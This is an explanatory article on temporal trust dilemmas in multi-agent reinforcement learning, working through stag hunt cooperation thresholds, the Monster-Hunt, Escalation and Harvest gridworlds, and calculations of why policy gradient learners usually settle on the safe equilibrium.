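# Temporal trust dilemmas in multi-agent reinforcement learning: why learners miss risky cooperation and settle for safe equilibria

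## The stag hunt and what changes when it is played over time

Multi-agent reinforcement learning studies computer programs, called agents, that share an environment and learn by trial and error to collect more numerical reward. A temporal trust dilemma is a game played over many steps in which two agents get the most reward by staying together, but either can instead secure a smaller reward alone. Cooperation and this safe fallback are both stable, but ordinary learning algorithms usually end in the fallback, where both agents get less than they would by cooperating.

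Tang, Yu and colleagues (2021) named these games in *Discovering Diverse Multi-Agent Strategic Behavior via Reward Randomization*. The difficulty is much older, and even a game with a single decision shows it.

### The stag hunt

The story comes from Jean-Jacques Rousseau's *Discourse on Inequality*. Some hunters are quietly tracking a stag when a hare runs past, and each of them must decide whether to stay with the stag or grab the hare. In the modern two-player version both players choose at the same moment, without seeing what the other does. Four payoffs describe the game. A player earns a when both hunt the stag, b for taking the hare while the other hunts the stag, d when both take hares, and c for hunting the stag alone, with a > b ≥ d > c. Tang and colleagues set a = 4, b = 3 and d = 1 and tried several values of c, of which −5 was the mildest:

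| | Partner hunts stag | Partner hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Hunt stag** | 4, 4 | −5, 3 |
| **Hunt hare** | 3, −5 | 1, 1 |

The first number in each cell is the row player's payoff. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing alone, and two of the four cells are equilibria. If both hunt the stag, a player who switches to the hare gets 3 instead of 4. If both hunt hares, a player who switches to the stag gets −5 instead of 1. In the other two cells, either player would gain by switching.

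Which action is better therefore depends on what the partner is likely to do. Let p be the probability that the partner hunts the stag. Hunting the stag then earns 4p − 5(1 − p) = 9p − 5 on average, and hunting the hare earns 3p + (1 − p) = 2p + 1. The two are equal when 7p = 6. So the stag is worth hunting only if the partner will join in with a probability above 6/7, or about 86 percent. This is the cooperation threshold, p*, and for any stag hunt it is

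p* = (d − c) / ((a − b) + (d − c)).

The formula contains c, a payoff that players receive at neither equilibrium. Setting c = −100 raises the threshold to 101/102, although the payoffs at both equilibria do not change. Payoffs that players receive only when their strategies do not form an equilibrium are called off-equilibrium payoffs. Learners receive them constantly while they are still exploring.

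A player is indifferent when p = 6/7, so there is a third equilibrium in which both players randomise, hunting the stag six times in seven and earning about 2.7 each. In *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017) leave this equilibrium out of their analysis because it is extremely unstable. Learning pushes both players away from it and towards one of the other two.

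### Payoff dominance and risk dominance

The economists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten named two ways an equilibrium can be attractive. The payoff-dominant equilibrium gives every player a higher payoff than any other equilibrium, and here it is the joint stag hunt. In a symmetric game with two actions, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one whose action does better against a partner who picks each action with probability one half. Against such a partner, hunting stag averages (4 − 5)/2 = −0.5 and hunting hare averages (3 + 1)/2 = 2, so hunting hare is risk-dominant. The safe action is risk-dominant whenever the threshold p* is above one half.

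In a footnote, Peysakhovich and Lerer mistakenly call hunting the stag risk-dominant if p* > 0.5. This contradicts their own rule that a player hunts only when it believes the partner will hunt with probability above p*. With a threshold that high, a partner who hunts half the time is not reliable enough to justify hunting. Elsewhere in the paper, they give the label to the safe equilibrium, as other authors do.

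The safe equilibrium is not risk-dominant in every stag hunt, though people often write as if it were. In *Environment Complexity and Nash Equilibria in a Sequential Social Dilemma*, Yasir, Howes and colleagues (2024) call joint foraging, their version of hunting hares, risk-dominant. But their payoffs are 25 for a joint hunt, 2 for foraging and −1 for meeting the stag alone, which puts p* at 3/26, or about 0.12. Hunting the stag is therefore both payoff-dominant and risk-dominant in their game.

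Risk dominance matters here because several kinds of learner tend towards the risk-dominant equilibrium. *Aspiration-based Perturbed Learning Automata in Games with Noisy Utility Measurements. Part A* (2025) studies simple learners that occasionally act at random, and attributes their attraction to the safe equilibrium to the loss a player suffers when its partner deviates. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, computes the long-run behaviour of another noisy learning rule on a stag hunt whose two equilibria have payoffs of 4 and 3. When the noise is small, the learners spend 99.995 percent of their time at the equilibrium with the payoff of 3.

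### Fear without greed

A player might refuse to cooperate because the partner may not cooperate, leaving the player with the worst payoff, or because the player could earn even more by betraying a partner who does. The literature calls the first motive fear and the second greed. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) defines both as inequalities between payoffs. Fear is present when mutual defection pays more than cooperating alone (d > c in the notation above), and greed is present when exploiting a cooperator pays more than mutual cooperation (b > a). *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) measures the strength of each motive by the difference between the two payoffs. Neither word implies an emotion, and *Greed and Fear in Network Reciprocity* makes the same point about its own use of them.

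In the stag hunt above, fear is 1 − (−5) = 6 and greed is 3 − 4 = −1, so a player who betrays a stag hunter earns 1 less than by cooperating. The threshold p* is fear divided by the sum of fear and this loss, or 6/(6 + 1).

The prisoner's dilemma has both greed and fear. Chicken, the third game in the usual set, has greed but no fear, as *Fairness over Equality* (2026) sets out. In Garrido-Merchán's version of the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation gives each player 3, mutual defection gives each 1, and a player who defects against a cooperator gets 5 while the cooperator gets 0. Defecting is better by 2 if the partner cooperates and by 1 if the partner defects. It is therefore better however confident a player is in its partner, so there is no cooperation threshold, and mutual defection is the only equilibrium. In the stag hunt, a player who is sure its partner will cooperate wants to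 cooperate too, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium even if the two meet only once.

In the prisoner's dilemma, repeated play with memory of past rounds can create a cooperative equilibrium where none existed. Suppose both players use grim trigger, which means cooperating until the other defects and then defecting forever. Each round of delay multiplies the value of a reward by γ, the discount factor, which lies between 0 and 1. Cooperating forever is worth 3/(1 − γ). Defecting now brings 5 at once and 1 in every later round, for a total of 5 + γ/(1 − γ). Garrido-Merchán calculates that cooperation is at least as good once γ reaches one half. The threat of punishment sustains cooperation, and a player who ignores history cannot make that threat.

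The stag hunt does not need the threat to make cooperation an equilibrium, because the joint hunt already is one, and it pays each player 4, the largest number in the table. Strategies that depend on history may add further equilibria, but none of them can pay more. Peysakhovich and Lerer leave such strategies out for this reason. Their players meet repeatedly and learn from it, but choose each round's action without reference to earlier rounds. This is a good argument about which outcomes are equilibria, but it does not rule out that memory could help two players find the good one. Peysakhovich and Lerer also note that conditionally cooperative algorithms written for social dilemmas could be run on their games.

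### Markov games and independent learners

The difficulty in a stag hunt is reaching an equilibrium that already exists. To determine whether learning programs reach it, we need to describe the games they play and how they learn.

A Markov game, also known as a stochastic game, extends a payoff table to many steps. At each step the game is in some state, for example the positions of two agents and a stag on a grid. Every agent picks an action, and the actions together determine each agent's reward and the probabilities of the next state. An agent's policy is its rule for acting: given what the agent observes, it assigns a probability to each available action. The agent tries to maximise its expected return, the sum of its rewards over time with later rewards discounted:

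V = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …].

A payoff table such as the stag hunt is the special case with only one state.

Policy gradient methods treat the policy as a function with adjustable parameters. In the one-shot stag hunt, the policy needs only one parameter θ, the probability of hunting the stag. In a grid game, it is usually a neural network with many parameters. The agent plays, uses its rewards to estimate how the expected return V would change if each parameter moved slightly, and takes a small step in the direction that raises V: θ ← θ + η∇V, where η is the step size and ∇V is the estimated slope. Most experiments on these games use a variant called proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how far the policy can move in one update because a large step based on a noisy estimate can ruin a working policy.

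The experience usually comes from self-play, in which agents train by playing against each other or against copies of themselves. In independent learning, the simplest arrangement, each agent maximises its own reward and treats the other as part of the environment. Peysakhovich and Lerer call this reactive training. An agent that learns this way does not reason about how its partner learns. As Leibo and colleagues point out, it experiences the partner's learning only as a changing environment. According to Garrido-Merchán, treating the partner as part of the environment is exact if the partner's policy is frozen, but fails when both agents learn at once, because every experience the agent has stored came from a partner that no longer behaves that way. *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry* (2026) starts from the same interdependence, in which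 each agent's policy updates change the returns of all the others.

Peysakhovich and Lerer note that if independent learners converge to deterministic strategies, they have converged to a Nash equilibrium. This is a weak guarantee in a stag hunt, because the equilibrium could be the one with a payoff of 4 or the one with a payoff of 1. Tang and colleagues take the open question to be which equilibrium a learning algorithm reaches. For policy gradient on the one-shot game, they prove an upper bound on the probability of reaching the better equilibrium, and this bound is low when hunting alone is heavily penalized.

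### The temporal version

Tang and colleagues use the term "temporal trust dilemmas" for Markov games that have both "risky" cooperative equilibria, which have high payoffs but are hard to discover, and "safe" non-cooperative ones with lower payoffs. "Trust dilemma" is an old name for the stag hunt, and "temporal" means that the game is played over many steps. Their three examples are Monster-Hunt and Escalation, both played on a small grid, and a simplified form of the online game Agar.io. They adapted the two grid games from Peysakhovich and Lerer, who four years earlier had built a set of Markov games with the incentives of a stag hunt and trained policy gradient learners on them.

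This is more a description than a formal definition, because "hard to discover" depends on the algorithm as well as the game. A better explorer could in principle make a temporal trust dilemma easy without any change to its rules. Leibo and colleagues offer a stricter test for the broader class of sequential social dilemmas. They choose a set of cooperative policies and a set of defecting ones, play them against each other, and put the average returns in a two-by-two table. If the table satisfies the inequalities of a social dilemma, the Markov game is a sequential social dilemma, and if it shows fear without greed, the dilemma is a stag hunt. Yasir and colleagues ran this kind of analysis on their own grid games and found that some reduce to stag hunt payoffs.

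Such a table leaves a lot out. Leibo and colleagues built two games that both reduced to a prisoner's dilemma, and found a factor that encouraged cooperation in one and discouraged it in the other. For the stag hunt, the most important omission is that agents have to learn how to cooperate before they can choose to. Hunting the stag is a single action in the one-shot game, available from the start, but on a grid it is a long series of moves that both agents have to learn. An agent that has not yet learned them cannot be a reliable partner, however much it would gain from being one.

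Suppose a hunt takes ten steps, and one wrong move by the partner leaves the other agent alone with the stag. A partner who makes the right move 90 percent of the time completes the hunt with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent. To reach the threshold of 6/7, the partner would need to make the right move about 98.5 percent of the time, but policies are close to random at the beginning of training. This may be part of why a favourable payoff table is not enough to produce cooperation. In the grid games of Yasir and colleagues, p* computed from the payoffs is only 0.12, but the learners still ended up foraging in some versions of the grid.

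A partner can also quit midway. In a one-shot game both players commit at the same instant, but over many steps each can watch what the other is starting to do and change course. An agent may see early signs that its partner is cooperating, or that it isn't. Harvest, another of Peysakhovich and Lerer's games, is built around the second possibility. A plant on a grid is worth 1 point to whoever picks it young, but 2 points to both agents if someone picks it after it matures. Waiting is a good equilibrium, but an agent that waits risks its partner giving up and picking the young plant.

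Finally, the stakes can grow as the game goes on. In Escalation, each step the agents take together earns the same reward, but the penalty for being abandoned increases with the number of steps already taken. In the formula for p*, this keeps the gain from cooperating fixed and lowers c at every step, so the agents need more and more confidence in each other to continue. Two agents can reasonably cooperate for a while and then stop, and Tang and colleagues note that stopping together after any given number of steps is a separate equilibrium.

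Agar.io fits the stag hunt less neatly than the grid games do. Two players who hunt side by side catch more, but the larger one can eat the smaller at any time for a large immediate reward. An agent therefore has some reason to fear its partner's greed as well as unreliability.

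## Rules and equilibria of the gridworld games

Monster-Hunt, Escalation and Harvest are each played by two agents on a 5-by-5 grid. At every step, both agents simultaneously move up, down, left or right, and they may share a cell. The version by Tang and colleagues has no action for standing still, but an agent at the edge can stay in place by moving into the border, which has no effect. Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Continuously Discovering Novel Strategies via Reward-Switching Policy Optimization*, reuse Monster-Hunt and Escalation and add a fifth action, staying put. Both groups run episodes of 50 steps with a discount factor of 0.99 and give the agents the coordinates of everything on the board. Peysakhovich and Lerer give their agents an image of the board instead.

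### Monster-Hunt

The board holds two agents, two apples and a monster, which start in different random cells. The rules are:

- An agent that steps onto an apple gets 2 points. If both step onto it at once, chance decides which of them gets the points.
- The monster moves one cell per step towards the nearest agent, and picks at random if both are equally near.
- If the monster ends up in a cell with one agent, that agent loses 2 points. If both agents are in the cell, each gains 5.
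- After an agent eats an apple, or the monster meets anyone, the apple or monster reappears in a random cell.
- The monster may stand on an apple, in which case the points add up. An agent that meets it there alone gets 2 − 2 = 0.

A programmer also has to decide whether the monster moves after the agents or at the same time. The estimates below assume the agents move first.

Monster-Hunt adapts Peysakhovich and Lerer's Markov Stag Hunt, in which a stag chases the agents around two plants. Each agent earns 5 points if they reach the stag together, and a plant is worth 1 point. The penalty for meeting the stag alone is g, which the experimenters vary. Peysakhovich and Lerer mention the stag reappearing elsewhere only after a joint catch, so an agent that has just met it alone may also have to escape it.

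In both games an agent can always avoid the penalty, whatever its partner does. Peysakhovich and Lerer note that the stag never catches an agent that keeps moving away. Even in a corner, if the stag is in one of the two neighbouring cells, the agent can step into the other, and the stag can only follow. Income from apples depends somewhat on the partner, since both agents are after the same two apples. An agent eating apples does a little better if its partner is busy with the monster.

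### Four ways to play Monster-Hunt

Zhou and colleagues sort the equilibria into four types. In Apple, the safe equilibrium, both agents eat apples and keep away from the monster. An agent that approached the monster would meet it alone and lose 2 points. The other three types are cooperative. In Chase, the agents join up and go after the monster. In Corner, they wait for it in the same corner, and in Edge, they wait in the same cell along a side of the grid. Waiting works because the monster moves toward the nearest agent, so it enters the cell where both are standing.

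A rough calculation shows how much these differ. If the monster always reappears in one of the other 24 cells with equal probability, it needs 4.2 steps on average to reach agents waiting in a corner. That allows about 12 catches in an episode of 50 steps, or 60 points for each agent. In the middle of an edge, the average wait falls to 3.3 steps, for about 15 catches and 75 points. Agents that walk towards the monster as it approaches close the gap by two cells per step. Starting from a random cell, they catch it in about 1.9 steps, for about 26 catches and 130 points. An agent that eats apples without competition needs roughly two steps for each, so it earns about 50 points at most. These estimates leave out the time agents take to find each other and any apples they pick up on the way.

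Waiting in a corner earns more than eating apples but less than half as much as chasing. Waiting is also easier to coordinate, because the agents only have to keep still, while chasing can require them to choose the same move. Suppose two agents share a cell and the monster is diagonally up and to the right of them. Going up and going right are equally good if both agents make the same move, but if one goes up and the other goes right, the monster steps onto one of them, and that agent loses 2 points.

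The border has 16 cells, and Zhou and colleagues observe that the many waiting strategies earn similar rewards. A learner that improves one through small changes can therefore easily end up at another. Tang and colleagues also report waiting in a corner and chasing, but not waiting at an edge.

Both groups identify these equilibria mainly by looking at what trained agents do, and Tang and colleagues rightly call theirs approximate. Standing still all the time is not exactly a best response to a partner that always waits in the corner. If an apple appears nearby while the monster is far away, an agent can fetch it, gain 2 extra points, and be back in time for the catch.

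### How reliable the partner has to be

Suppose the monster and an apple are both one step away, the partner will join the agent at the monster with probability p, and the agent's choice does not affect the value of the rest of the episode. Meeting the monster is worth 5p − 2(1 − p) = 7p − 2 on average, and the apple is worth 2, so the monster is the better choice only if p is above 4/7, or about 57 percent. This is the cooperation threshold p* for a stag hunt with a = 5, b = d = 2 and c = −2.

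This is a single decision from a long game, and a demanding one, because the nearest apple is usually more than one step away. If the alternative is to step aside and get nothing, meeting the monster is the better choice when p is above 2/7.

If an untrained partner's position is uniformly random, it is in the monster's cell with probability 1/25, far below either figure. Meeting the monster is then worth 5/25 − 2 × 24/25 = −1.72 points on average. At this stage an agent is right to avoid the monster, even though the highest rewards in the game come from it.

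Zhou and colleagues give the value of an apple as 2 points in their main text but 1 point in their appendix. With apples worth 1, the threshold in the same decision falls from 4/7 to 3/7, which is below one half, so meeting the monster becomes risk-dominant. Anyone reproducing their results should check which value the code uses.

The Markov Stag Hunt has the smaller value by design. Its threshold is (1 + g)/(5 + g), where g is the penalty, so a penalty of 1 gives a threshold of only 1/3. The safe action becomes risk-dominant when the threshold exceeds one half, which requires a penalty above 3, at least by this one-step measure.

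### Escalation

In Escalation, one cell of the board is lit. When both agents step onto it, each gets 1 point and a random neighbouring cell lights up instead. They each get another point every time both follow the light. If only one follows, it loses 0.9L points, where L is the number of joint steps in the streak so far, and the agent that left gets 0. Peysakhovich and Lerer let the factor multiplying L vary, and Tang and colleagues set it at 0.9.

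Zhou and colleagues spell out the order of events. L is 0 when the agents first meet on the light. Both receive their point, L goes up by 1, the light moves, and the agents choose their next move. An agent that waits alone on the light before the streak begins therefore loses no points. Both agents can see where the light has gone, so the only uncertainty is whether the partner will go there too.

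After a streak of L, the next step is a stag hunt with these payoffs:

| | Partner follows | Partner leaves |
|---|---|---|
| **Follow the light** | 1, 1 | −0.9L, 0 |
| **Leave** | 0, −0.9L | 0, 0 |

An agent that deserts a faithful partner gets 0 instead of 1, so greed is −1 however long the streak is. Fear is 0.9L, so it grows with the streak. The abandoned agent takes the large penalty, and the deserter gains nothing from it.

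*The Evolution of Trust* (Nesterov-Rappoport, 2022), an undergraduate thesis that reimplements the three grid games of Peysakhovich and Lerer, wrongly suggests that trained agents play a game of chicken at the end of an episode over who takes the punishment. Chicken requires greed, which is absent from the thesis's own code because an agent that deserts its partner gets 0 instead of 1. A last-minute desertion is more likely an error or an exploratory move than an attempt to gain an advantage.

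The payoffs also show why stopping together is an equilibrium at any length L. Suppose the partner will leave after 10 steps. Leaving earlier gives up points, and following for an eleventh step loses 9 points, so the best reply is also to leave after 10 steps. If a broken streak ends the game, each agent earns L points, and the best equilibrium is to follow the light until the episode ends.

An agent needs the current length of the streak to leave after exactly L steps. Peysakhovich and Lerer include L in the agents' observations, as do Zhou and colleagues. Tang and colleagues leave it out and use a network with memory, which has to keep track of L.

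### When to stop following the light

Let q be the probability that the partner follows the light on the next step. Assume that leaving is worth 0 and that the game ends if either agent leaves. Let V be the value of everything after the next step, if both agents take it. Following is worth q(1 + V) − (1 − q) × 0.9L, so it pays if

q > 0.9L / (0.9L + 1 + V).

If the agent expects nothing after the next step, V = 0 and the threshold is 0.47 after one joint step, 0.64 after two and 0.90 after ten. An agent that expects to cooperate for a long time can accept more risk. If continuing after ten steps would bring another 9 points, for example, the threshold falls from 0.90 to 9/19, or 0.47. An agent that expects to stop soon therefore has a good reason to stop now.

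Suppose the partner tries to follow the light forever but slips on 5 percent of its moves, independently at each step, and there is no discounting. After a streak of length L, one more step has an expected gain of 0.95 × 1 and an expected loss of 0.05 × 0.9L, which are equal when L is 21.1. The expected loss grows with L, so once another step is not worth taking, no later step is either. The best response is therefore to leave after a streak of about 21. This earns about 7.7 points on average, compared with about 5.2 for staying until the partner slips or 50 steps have passed.

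Under the same assumptions, the best response to a partner that slips 10 percent of the time is to leave after about 10 steps. Staying for all 50 steps is worthwhile only if the partner slips less than about 2.2 percent of the time. A partner that picks one of four directions at random follows the light a quarter of the time. The best response is then to take the first joint step, which carries no risk, and leave before the second.

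These are best responses to a fixed partner. During training, however, the partner is also learning, so if one agent stops at 21, the other learns to stop there too. A small error rate can therefore lead to a shorter equilibrium.

### What happens after a broken streak

Published descriptions of Escalation differ on what happens when a player leaves. In Tang and colleagues' main text, the light reappears in a random cell, but in their appendix and the notes released with their code, the game ends. Nesterov-Rappoport uses a third rule.

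| Version | If one agent leaves | If both leave together |
|---|---|---|
| Peysakhovich and Lerer | Penalty, game ends | Game ends |
| Tang and colleagues, main text | Penalty, a random cell lights up | No penalty |
| Tang and colleagues, appendix | Penalty, game ends | No penalty, play continues |
| Zhou and colleagues | Penalty, game ends | Game ends |
| Nesterov-Rappoport | Penalty, streak returns to 0, light stays where it is | Streak returns to 0, light stays where it is |

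The choice affects how bad the short equilibria are. If the game ends when the agents leave, two agents that stop after 5 steps earn 5 points each. If play continues and the light stays where it is, they can step off together, lose about two steps getting back, and begin a new streak with the penalty reset to zero. Repeating this for 50 steps earns each agent about 35 points. The payoff from playing safe is then much closer to that of the best equilibrium, so a learner that settles for it loses much less.

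It also affects how much trust a long streak requires. Let W be the value of starting again after a break, and assume it is the same whichever agent caused the break. Following the light now pays if

q > 0.9L / (0.9L + 1 + V − W),

as long as 1 + V is greater than W. A fresh start makes leaving more attractive, so the threshold rises. In the example with L = 10 and V = 9, a fresh start worth 5 points raises it from 0.47 to 0.64. A deserter can then gain something from leaving an unreliable partner early, namely a new streak with a low penalty. It still gains nothing by leaving a partner it can rely on, unless the new streak is worth more than the old one.

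Scores from different versions are therefore hard to compare. Tang and colleagues measure success in Escalation by the total number of joint steps per episode. This total is the length of one streak if a break ends the game, but if play continues, it may be the sum of several short streaks, which need far less trust than a single long one.

### Harvest

Harvest has no monster and no penalties. Plants appear at random on the board, with at most four at a time. Each plant starts young and matures with a fixed probability, r_mature, at every step. A mature plant dies with probability r_death at every step. Peysakhovich and Lerer choose the two probabilities so that a plant lives for 20 steps on average (1/r_mature + 1/r_death = 20). An agent picks a plant by moving over it. A young plant gives 1 point to the agent that picks it, and a mature plant gives 2 points to each agent, whichever one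 picks it.

In the good equilibrium, both agents wait for plants to mature before picking them. In the bad one, they pick every plant as soon as they can, because the partner will take any plant left to grow. Both agents get the same reward from a mature plant, so they have no reason to compete for it. Taking a young plant from a patient partner earns 1 point instead of 2, so for a single plant Harvest also has fear without greed. The fear is milder than in the other two games because an agent that waits in vain gets 0 rather than a negative reward.

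Suppose both agents are next to the same young plant, which will mature if neither grabs it now. If both grab it, each gets it half the time. Let p be the probability that the partner waits. Waiting is worth 2p, and grabbing is worth p + (1 − p)/2, so waiting is better if p is above 1/3.

But a plant takes many steps to mature, and the partner can decide to take it at any of them. Suppose r_mature is 0.1, so that a plant stays young for ten steps on average, and that an agent picks it as soon as it matures. At each step the plant may mature, and if it does not, the partner takes it with probability h. The chance that it matures before the partner takes it is 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9h). Waiting is worth twice this chance, while taking the plant now is worth 1 for certain. Waiting is therefore better only if h is below about 0.11, so the partner has to leave the plant alone at least 89 percent of the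 time at each step. The threshold of 1/3 for a single decision understates how patient the partner needs to be.

The rate at which new plants appear in Harvest is also up to the programmer, and it can change the incentives. Picking a young plant wastes a point when plants are rare, but makes room for another when the board is full. Suppose plants take 15 steps to mature and a new one appears as soon as an agent picks one. Four plants left to mature then bring each agent at most 4 × 2/15 = 0.53 points per step. An agent that reaches a new young plant every two steps earns 0.5 points per step without having to trust anyone. Waiting gains hardly anything with these settings, so Harvest is a clear stag hunt only if new plants appear slowly enough or mature quickly enough.

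## Why policy gradient settles on the safe equilibrium

Policy gradient usually misses the cooperative equilibrium even in the one-shot stag hunt, where agents don't have to learn to reach the stag. This game is simple enough that we can calculate how often policy gradient fails.

### Which way the gradient points

Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the probabilities with which the two agents hunt the stag. Agent 1's expected payoff is

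U₁ = aθ₁θ₂ + cθ₁(1 − θ₂) + b(1 − θ₁)θ₂ + d(1 − θ₁)(1 − θ₂).

Policy gradient changes θ₁ in proportion to the slope of U₁, treating θ₂ as fixed:

∂U₁/∂θ₁ = (a − b)θ₂ − (d − c)(1 − θ₂).

The first term is what agent 1 gains by hunting stag when its partner does too, and the second is what it loses when its partner doesn't. With D = (a − b) + (d − c), the slope is D(θ₂ − p*), where p* is the cooperation threshold. An update therefore makes agent 1 hunt stag more often if θ₂, its partner's current probability of hunting stag, is above p*, and less often if it is below. Agent 2's slope is D(θ₁ − p*) by the same reasoning.

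With payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and −5, agent 1's slope is 7θ₂ − 6. If both agents start by hunting half the time, both slopes are −2.5, so both hunt less. This makes the slopes steeper, until they reach −6 when neither agent hunts. The largest upward slope is only 1, which occurs when the partner always hunts.

Two agents who each hunt the stag half the time catch it together in a quarter of their games, so they often receive the payoff of 4. They learn to avoid the stag despite this experience, because the hare gives a higher average payoff against such a partner.

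### An upper bound on success

Tang and colleagues use these slopes to limit how often policy gradient can succeed. They write a − b = ε(d − c), with ε between 0 and 1, so the gain from joining a partner's hunt is a fraction ε of the loss from hunting alone. Both starting probabilities are uniformly random between 0 and 1. Their Theorem 1 states that the chance of reaching the stag equilibrium is then at most

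(2ε + ε²) / (1 + 2ε + ε²).

The proof starts by putting a − b = ε(d − c) into the formula for p*, which gives p* = 1/(1 + ε). If both agents start below p*, both slopes are negative. Both probabilities then fall, which keeps the slopes negative, and the agents end up hunting only hares. So the agents can learn to hunt the stag only if at least one starts at p* or above. The chance that both start below p* is p*², so the chance of success is at most 1 − p*², which is the same bound in a shorter form.

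Tang and colleagues' bound rests on the correct condition that at least one of the two probabilities must increase at the beginning. At one point in the proof, they write that both must increase, which is incorrect. Suppose c = −5, agent 1 always hunts the stag and agent 2 hunts it 80 percent of the time. The slopes are −0.4 for agent 1 and +1 for agent 2. Agent 1 hunts the stag slightly less at first, but agent 2 soon passes the threshold of 6/7, and both end up hunting the stag.

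### The exact chance

The bound is loose because it allows for success from every start with one agent above p*, and most of these starts fail. For example, if θ₁ is 0.95 and θ₂ is 0.5, the slopes are −2.5 for agent 1 and +0.65 for agent 2, so agent 1's probability of hunting stag falls almost four times as fast as agent 2's rises.

Tang and colleagues stop at the bound, and the following calculation is not theirs. It assumes that both agents climb the exact slopes in very small steps, adjusting the probabilities themselves. Adding the two slopes shows that θ₁ + θ₂ changes at the rate

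D(θ₁ + θ₂ − 2p*).

The sum θ₁ + θ₂ grows if it starts above 2p* and shrinks if it starts below. Subtracting the slopes shows that the difference between the agents always shrinks, so they end up at the same equilibrium as their sum moves away from 2p*. The two basins of attraction, the sets of starts that lead to each equilibrium, meet on the line θ₁ + θ₂ = 2p*. Keeping the probabilities between 0 and 1 does not move this line, because an agent's probability rises to 1 only if its partner's is above p*, and from there both agents converge to hunting stag.

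All possible starts form a square with sides of length 1. If p* is at least one half, the starts that lead to the stag form a triangle in one corner, with two sides of length 2 − 2p*. Its area, and therefore the chance of success, is

2(1 − p*)².

If p* is below one half, the starts that lead to the hare form the triangle, and the chance of success is 1 − 2p*². The table uses this formula with the payoffs that Tang and colleagues tested, a = 4, b = 3 and d = 1. The last column gives the chance that at least one of ten independent runs succeeds.

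| c | Threshold p* | Theorem 1 bound | Exact chance | At least one success in ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 6/7 | 26.5% | 4.1% | 34% |
| −20 | 21/22 | 8.9% | 0.41% | 4.1% |
| −50 | 51/52 | 3.8% | 0.074% | 0.74% |
| −100 | 101/102 | 2.0% | 0.019% | 0.19% |

For c = −5, both agents start above the threshold 2.0 percent of the time, and exactly one does 24.5 percent of the time. These add up to the 26.5 percent bound, but only one in twelve of the starts with exactly one agent above the threshold leads to the stag equilibrium.

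The gap widens as the penalty grows, because the bound shrinks roughly in proportion to ε and the exact chance in proportion to ε². Tang and colleagues infer that policy gradient needs at least on the order of 1/ε restarts for a fixed chance of success, but the number it actually needs grows like 1/ε². At c = −100, the bound allows an average as low as 51 starts per success, while the exact average is 5,202.

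In their introduction, Tang and colleagues write that policy gradient needs an exponentially large number of exploration steps. This does not follow for the one-shot game, where doubling a large penalty only quadruples the number of restarts. Exponential growth is more plausible in a game with many steps, where agents must first make a series of correct moves by chance.

Part of the failure comes from treating the partner as fixed. In the example with θ₁ = 0.95 and θ₂ = 0.5, both agents would reach the stag if agent 1 kept hunting long enough for agent 2 to catch up. Ordinary policy gradient ignores this because agent 1's slope depends only on what agent 2 does now. *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry* studies a learner that adds a correction for its influence on its partner's learning. If the correction's direction meets a certain condition,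 the learners are more likely to enter the basin of the equilibrium they are aiming for. In stag hunt experiments, learners with the correction entered the cooperative basin more often. The correction should fade out once they are in the basin, because a permanent one could change where learning stops.

### Neural networks and sampled games

The exact chances assume uniform starts, exact slopes and direct control over the probabilities. None of this holds when PPO trains a neural network.

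The starting point probably matters most. An untrained network usually gives its actions similar probabilities, so both agents start near one half and θ₁ + θ₂ is close to 1. This sum is below 2p* whenever p* is above one half. Drawing the starting probabilities uniformly occasionally produces two agents that are both already likely to choose stag, but this hardly ever happens when both start near one half. The 4.1 percent for c = −5 therefore overestimates how often such networks would reach the stag equilibrium.

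A second difference helps the agents cooperate. A network outputs a score for each action, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. When a probability is close to 0 or 1, changing the score barely moves it. An agent that is almost certain to hunt therefore gives up hunting more slowly, which gives its partner more time to join in. Repeating the calculation with one adjustable score per agent, but still with uniform starting probabilities, raises the chance for c = −5 from 4.1 to about 10 percent.

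Replicator dynamics, a standard model of evolution in games, has a similar effect. In this model, a strategy's share grows in proportion to both its current share and its advantage over the average. *Average Case Performance of Replicator Dynamics in Potential Games* (2014) calculates that the stag basin covers 26.4 percent of all starts in a game with p* = 2/3, whereas the formula for gradient ascent gives 22.2 percent. (According to the paper's text, players hunt the hare two thirds of the time at the mixed equilibrium, but its basin formula fits only if they hunt the stag that often.) *Payoff-Based Certificates for Convergence to Pure Nash Equilibria under Replicator Dynamics* (2026) defines a region of starts from which the dynamics are certain to converge to a chosen equilibrium. In coordination games with two actions, this region is the whole basin, but with more actions it may be only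 part of it.

It also matters whether the agents share a network. If they do, θ₁ and θ₂ are equal from the start, and the chance of success from a uniform start is 1 − p*. For c = −5 that is 14.3 percent, over three times the figure for two separate learners. Models of a single evolving population have the same property. In an example from *Evolutionary game theory and population dynamics*, stag hunters take over if they start as more than 3/5 of the population, which covers 40 percent of possible starting shares. Two separate gradient learners with the same threshold would succeed from 32 percent of starts.

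Finally, agents have to estimate the slopes from sampled games, and rare large penalties make the estimates erratic. Suppose c = −100 and the partner hunts the stag nine times in ten. Hunting the stag is worth −6.4 on average, but an agent that hunts it five times has a 59 percent chance of meeting no penalty. The stag then looks better than the hare until a single −100 reverses the estimate. Large batches reduce this noise, and PPO reduces its effect by limiting each update. Noise can push a pair that starts close to the boundary across it in either direction, but two agents that start near one half are far from it when the threshold is 6/7 or more.

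Tang and colleagues ran PPO ten times for each of the four penalties. It rarely reached the stag, and did so less often as the penalty grew. The theory predicts the same trend, but ten runs are too few to measure such small chances. If PPO succeeded as often as the formula predicts, there would still be about a two-in-three chance that all ten runs at c = −5 would fail. Even a true success rate of 10 percent would produce ten straight failures about a third of the time.

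They also trained PPO on a version with ten rounds and c = −50, in which each agent sees what both did in the previous round. The two agents' combined score was 20 in every run, which is what ten rounds of hares bring, while ten joint hunts would bring 80. Remembering one round did not help the agents find the better equilibrium. But with a threshold of 51/52 this was a hard test, and memory might help more when the penalty is smaller.

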